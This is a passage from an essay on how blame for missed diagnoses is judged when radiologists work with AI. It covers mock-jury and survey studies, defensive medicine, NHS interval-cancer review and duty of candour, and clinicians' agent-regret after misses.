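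A radiologist who overrules a correct flag should be judged by her reason for dismissing it, even though this kind of miss looks worst because the AI had pointed to the right place. In the earlier screening example, the AI flagged 484 women whom the radiologist had cleared, and 472 of them were healthy. A radiologist who dismissed all those flags would have been right more than 97% of the time. If she wrote "unchanged since the last mammogram" when the mass had plainly grown, she deserves blame, since she could have checked. If she took the mass for overlapping tissue, and so did half the radiologists who saw the AI's mark in a blind test, her decision was reasonable despite the bad outcome.

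### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested in *NEJM AI* in 2025 whether the public sees such cases the same way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that they showed more than 1,300 people two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered brain damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Each participant received one of five versions at random and decided whether the radiologist was liable. These are some of the results for the brain bleed:

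| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, with the error rate of its negative results | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, Bettelheim reported in November 2026. Again, fewer did so when the AI had missed it too. Participants who learned how often the AI was wrong were more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suspects that people who don't learn this think "AI is magic".

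Judging a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that an AI correctly flagged is at least partly justified. The flag gave her information and a second chance to find the bleed, so she came closer to meeting both the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility. How much closer depends on how often such flags are right. Jurors who assume the AI is never wrong will think she ignored near-proof, so telling them its error rate helps them judge her by what she could have known.

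The choice of error rate matters, though. In the invented service, only 3 of the 7,000 mammograms the AI cleared show cancer, so 0.04% of its "normal" results are wrong. The AI misses 3 of 60 cancers, or 5%. A lawyer defending a radiologist who trusted a "normal" result would quote the 0.04% and the patient's lawyer would prefer the 5%, so jurors would need someone to explain the difference. The smaller figure is the better guide to whether trusting that result was reasonable, because it describes the women whose scans the AI clears.

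Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up the team published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. They gave 282 people the brain bleed case with a correct AI flag. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the flag. She missed the bleed in both versions. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

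This seems a reasonable reaction, since two readings usually mean more care. It also gives radiologists a legal reason to read the scan before looking at the AI's result, which several researchers recommend anyway. But two hurried glances would look the same as two careful readings in a short case description, so a real court should ask for the reading times. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality, as it did for the radiologist who signed the "normal" report.

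Doctors who depart from AI advice on treatment can also face harsher judgement. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

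When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the reasonableness of doctors who accepted its advice at 5.45 on average, and that of doctors who rejected it at 4.74. German physicians, whose opinions carry great weight in German courts, gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who accepted its advice and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings in every group. However, Americans rated doctors who gave the non-standard dose higher if the AI had recommended it (5.16) than if it had recommended the standard dose (4.74), although the harm was the same. All these averages are above the middle of the scale, so most people still didn't consider doctors unreasonable for rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose, even though they rated them lower for it.

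### How people spread responsibility

Surveys can ask about the responsibility of everyone involved in a diagnosis, whereas a jury deciding whether a radiologist is liable does not need to rate the developer. *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 1,653 people in Germany. Each read one of 16 versions of a story about Maria, a patient having a breast image checked for a tumour. Her physician took advice from either an AI or a colleague. The advice was right or wrong, and the physician followed or rejected it. Participants then rated each party's moral responsibility from 0 to 6.

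The physician scored highest for responsibility in every scenario, averaging 5.22 when an AI gave the advice and 5.02 when a colleague did. After a wrong diagnosis, her score was almost the same whether she had followed wrong AI advice or overruled correct AI advice. The developers scored 3.56 when she had followed wrong advice but only 1.14 when she had overruled correct advice, and the AI itself scored 2.72 and 0.87. A colleague who gave wrong advice that the physician followed scored 4.66, nearly as high as the physician.

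Krügel and colleagues stress that people assigned less total responsibility to humans when an AI gave the advice (13.70 against 15.77 after a wrong diagnosis). They suggest that some responsibility "evaporates" if, as most ethicists think, the AI cannot bear any. This conclusion is doubtful because the AI replaced a human colleague, leaving one fewer human to rate, so a lower human total is unsurprising. Averaged over all the stories, people rated the physician and the hospital's managers as more responsible with AI than without it, and the AI's developers as more responsible than the colleague's instructors. People seem to have shifted much of the missing colleague's responsibility to other humans.

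Radiologists' judgments of responsibility depend more on how AI is used. For *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2023) surveyed 105 Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, and 47 replied. When AI reads alongside human readers, 65.9% considered the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree. When AI reads alone, only 12.8% did, and more of them held the healthcare provider and the developer responsible. Nearly half also held the AI system itself responsible when it reads alone, so this view is not limited to the German public. The sample is small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

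A similar pattern appears among clinicians who prescribe drugs. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US prescribers about an AI agent whose prescription causes a serious reaction. In two scenarios, the agent acted without reporting its confidence to the clinician. In the other two, it reported its confidence and referred the case to the clinician, who agreed with it. Respondents rated five parties from 0 to 5.

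On average, respondents held the AI company, regulator and health system more responsible than the individuals in every scenario. But "individuals" combines the clinician with the patient, who scored lowest throughout, so this average is little help in comparing the clinician with the company. The smaller differences are more useful. Respondents assigned clinicians who approved a prescription 0.16 points less responsibility when the AI had been confident than when it had been unsure. They assigned the AI company 0.29 points more when its agent had been confident and wrong without consulting anyone. Only three respondents were radiologists, and most came from one university hospital system.

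### Control and knowledge, or hindsight and nearness

Some of these judgements follow the control and knowledge conditions quite well. The Swedish radiologists held a colleague much less responsible for scans that AI reads alone. The German participants held developers responsible mainly when their system's advice was wrong and the physician followed it. The prescribers expected more of a clinician who knew the AI's output was uncertain.

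The physician's high score in Germany is harder to defend. Respondents could not tell from the story whether she had time to examine the image, how often the AI was wrong, or how visible the tumour was. People who cared about control would want to know these things before giving her more than 5 out of 6. Respondents may instead have assigned responsibility to the person nearest to the patient. One respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, thought it unfair to blame a professional when an AI acts "completely independently". That makes sense if being close to the AI's decision means having control over it, but a radiologist can be close to a decision and have only 16 seconds to influence it.

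*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments outside medicine in which people held the human user less responsible when a developer was added to the chain of events, while their judgements of the AI hardly changed. An inquiry that describes only what the radiologist did will therefore tend to exaggerate her blame, which is a practical reason to examine earlier choices before judging her.

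None of these studies properly measured the effect of hindsight. Every mock juror knew that there was a bleed or a cancer, so hindsight may have raised the figures in all five groups, including the 56% who sided with the patient when there was no AI. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask some people to judge the same reading without telling them what the patient turned out to have. Participants in Germany assigned the physician the same responsibility for missing a tumour as for diagnosing one that was not there, though most people would rather have the false alarm. This is evidence against the idea that a bad outcome fully explains how people assign responsibility.

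These findings are probably best used to predict how people will react, not to decide what clinicians deserve. Brady quotes an American appeals court that rightly asked whether the radiologist had used reasonable skill and care, not whether an average radiologist would have detected the abnormality. A blind test can help answer the court's question, but investigators still have to ask how the radiologist read the scan.

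### Needless tests

A radiologist who knows how jurors react may decide never to overrule an AI flag. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on both mock-jury studies, told Penn State that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". Her caution would then cause patients anxiety and lead to further tests. One of the Swedish radiologists expected to face this problem "all the time", because AI detects so many findings.

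In the earlier screening example, the radiologist reading alone finds 45 of the 60 cancers among 10,000 women and needlessly recalls 497 women. If she also recalls everyone the AI flags, she finds 57 cancers and needlessly recalls 969 women. Finding twelve more cancers may be worth 472 more needless recalls, but the screening programme should decide that by weighing the women's interests, not leave it to radiologists who fear being sued.

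Defensive medicine can also make doctors do less. *Explainability matters* (2025) warns that doctors may suspend their own judgement and follow AI mainly to limit their responsibility. A radiologist might drop a faint suspicion about a scan when the AI reports "normal", knowing that having agreed with the AI will help her if she is wrong. This would worsen automation bias and harm the patients her reading is supposed to protect.

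How often this happens is unknown, since the mock-jury experiments measured what jurors think, not what radiologists order. Bernstein's findings still suggest that giving courts the AI's error rates and having radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's result would be inexpensive protections. Having radiologists write down their reason for overruling each AI flag would also help. None of these measures requires a radiologist to recall a patient she believes is healthy.

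### What the hospital owes the patient

England's breast screening programme already has a procedure for reviewing interval cancers, and a service could adapt it for AI. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* reports that about 6,000 women a year in England develop one. The screening service compares the mammogram taken at diagnosis with the earlier one, and *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* allows six months for this comparison.

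The programme's *Interval cancers explained infographic* divides every 100 reviewed cancers into three groups. In 80, reviewers see no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram. In 13, they see only subtle changes that most readers would not have detected, and the woman can have the findings if she asks. In the remaining 7, most readers would have detected the cancer, and the service must formally apologise under the duty of candour, a legal duty to be open with patients when care goes wrong. If these proportions held for all 6,000 women, about 420 a year would be due an apology.

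Under *Process for disclosing audit and duty of candour*, the service writes to the woman to offer her the outcome of the review when the duty applies. She can discuss it with the director of screening or another clinician, receive it in writing, or decline. Offering the choice is considerate, because some people having cancer treatment do not want to go over an old mistake.

AI makes two changes necessary. The service should tell a woman if no person read her mammogram, because she won't know to ask. It also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Duty of candour* explains that a missed cancer is not automatically a safety incident, because every screening programme expects some, but becomes one if an audit finds that something went wrong. An AI could miss a cancer that most human readers would have seen, while still performing exactly as its developer promised. Even though nothing has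 then gone wrong with the programme as a whole, the woman should get the apology, just as she would if a radiologist had missed her cancer.

A useful explanation would tell the patient what the AI reported, whether a person looked at the scan, how many misses the service expected and why it accepted that number. It should also say whether the delay affected her treatment, as far as anyone can tell. A clinical director can say he is sorry the service missed her cancer and acknowledge that he chose to have AI read scans like hers without a radiologist. He should admit fault only if there was some, for example if he had skipped a test of the software.

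A woman whose cancer was missed is also entitled to expect that the service will learn from the miss. *Breast screening reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* introduced yearly learning reviews led by each service's director of breast screening. If AI misread the scan, the service should also send the case to the developer and add the scan to the old mammograms it uses to test updates. It should be slower to change the AI's threshold, because making the AI more cautious after every miss would gradually increase the number of healthy women recalled, and those women are unlikely to complain about the threshold.

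### Guilt without fault

Clinicians can suffer after a miss that was not their fault. Brady puts the average error rate in everyday radiology at 3% to 5%, so every radiologist will miss things, and some patients will die as a result. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also warns that radiologists who hand over reading to AI may suffer moral injury, the distress of taking part in something that seems wrong, when they see the AI's errors. This is only a prediction, but it seems plausible for a radiologist whose name is on the report.

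High expectations of clinicians can worsen their self-blame after a missed diagnosis. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, describes the burden assistive AI may place on physicians as "immense, almost superhuman." A radiologist who believes she should catch every AI error will blame herself for errors most of her colleagues would also have missed.

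The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished guilt from what he called agent-regret, the pain of having caused harm, even through no fault of one's own. His example was a blameless lorry driver like the one in Kiener's case. We try to console the driver, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. A radiologist who took proper care can likewise regret her part in the missed cancer, and want to speak to the patient, without concluding that she did wrong. Telling her to feel nothing would be unkind and probably wouldn't work.

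The hospital can help the clinician by sharing the results of the blind test with her. If six out of ten colleagues missed the same cancer when they saw the AI's "normal" result, that gives her better grounds for forgiving herself than a manager's assurance that these things happen. The hospital should also tell her how it contributed to the miss, for example through the pace it set, and keep any disciplinary inquiry separate from her conversation with the patient.

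Krügel and colleagues worry that people may tolerate wrong diagnoses more easily if they expect some of the blame to fall on AI. A radiologist who did not look at the scan should not be able to take comfort in the AI's result, and neither should a manager who gave her no time to look. The hospital should therefore finish its inquiry before telling anyone involved that they were not at fault.
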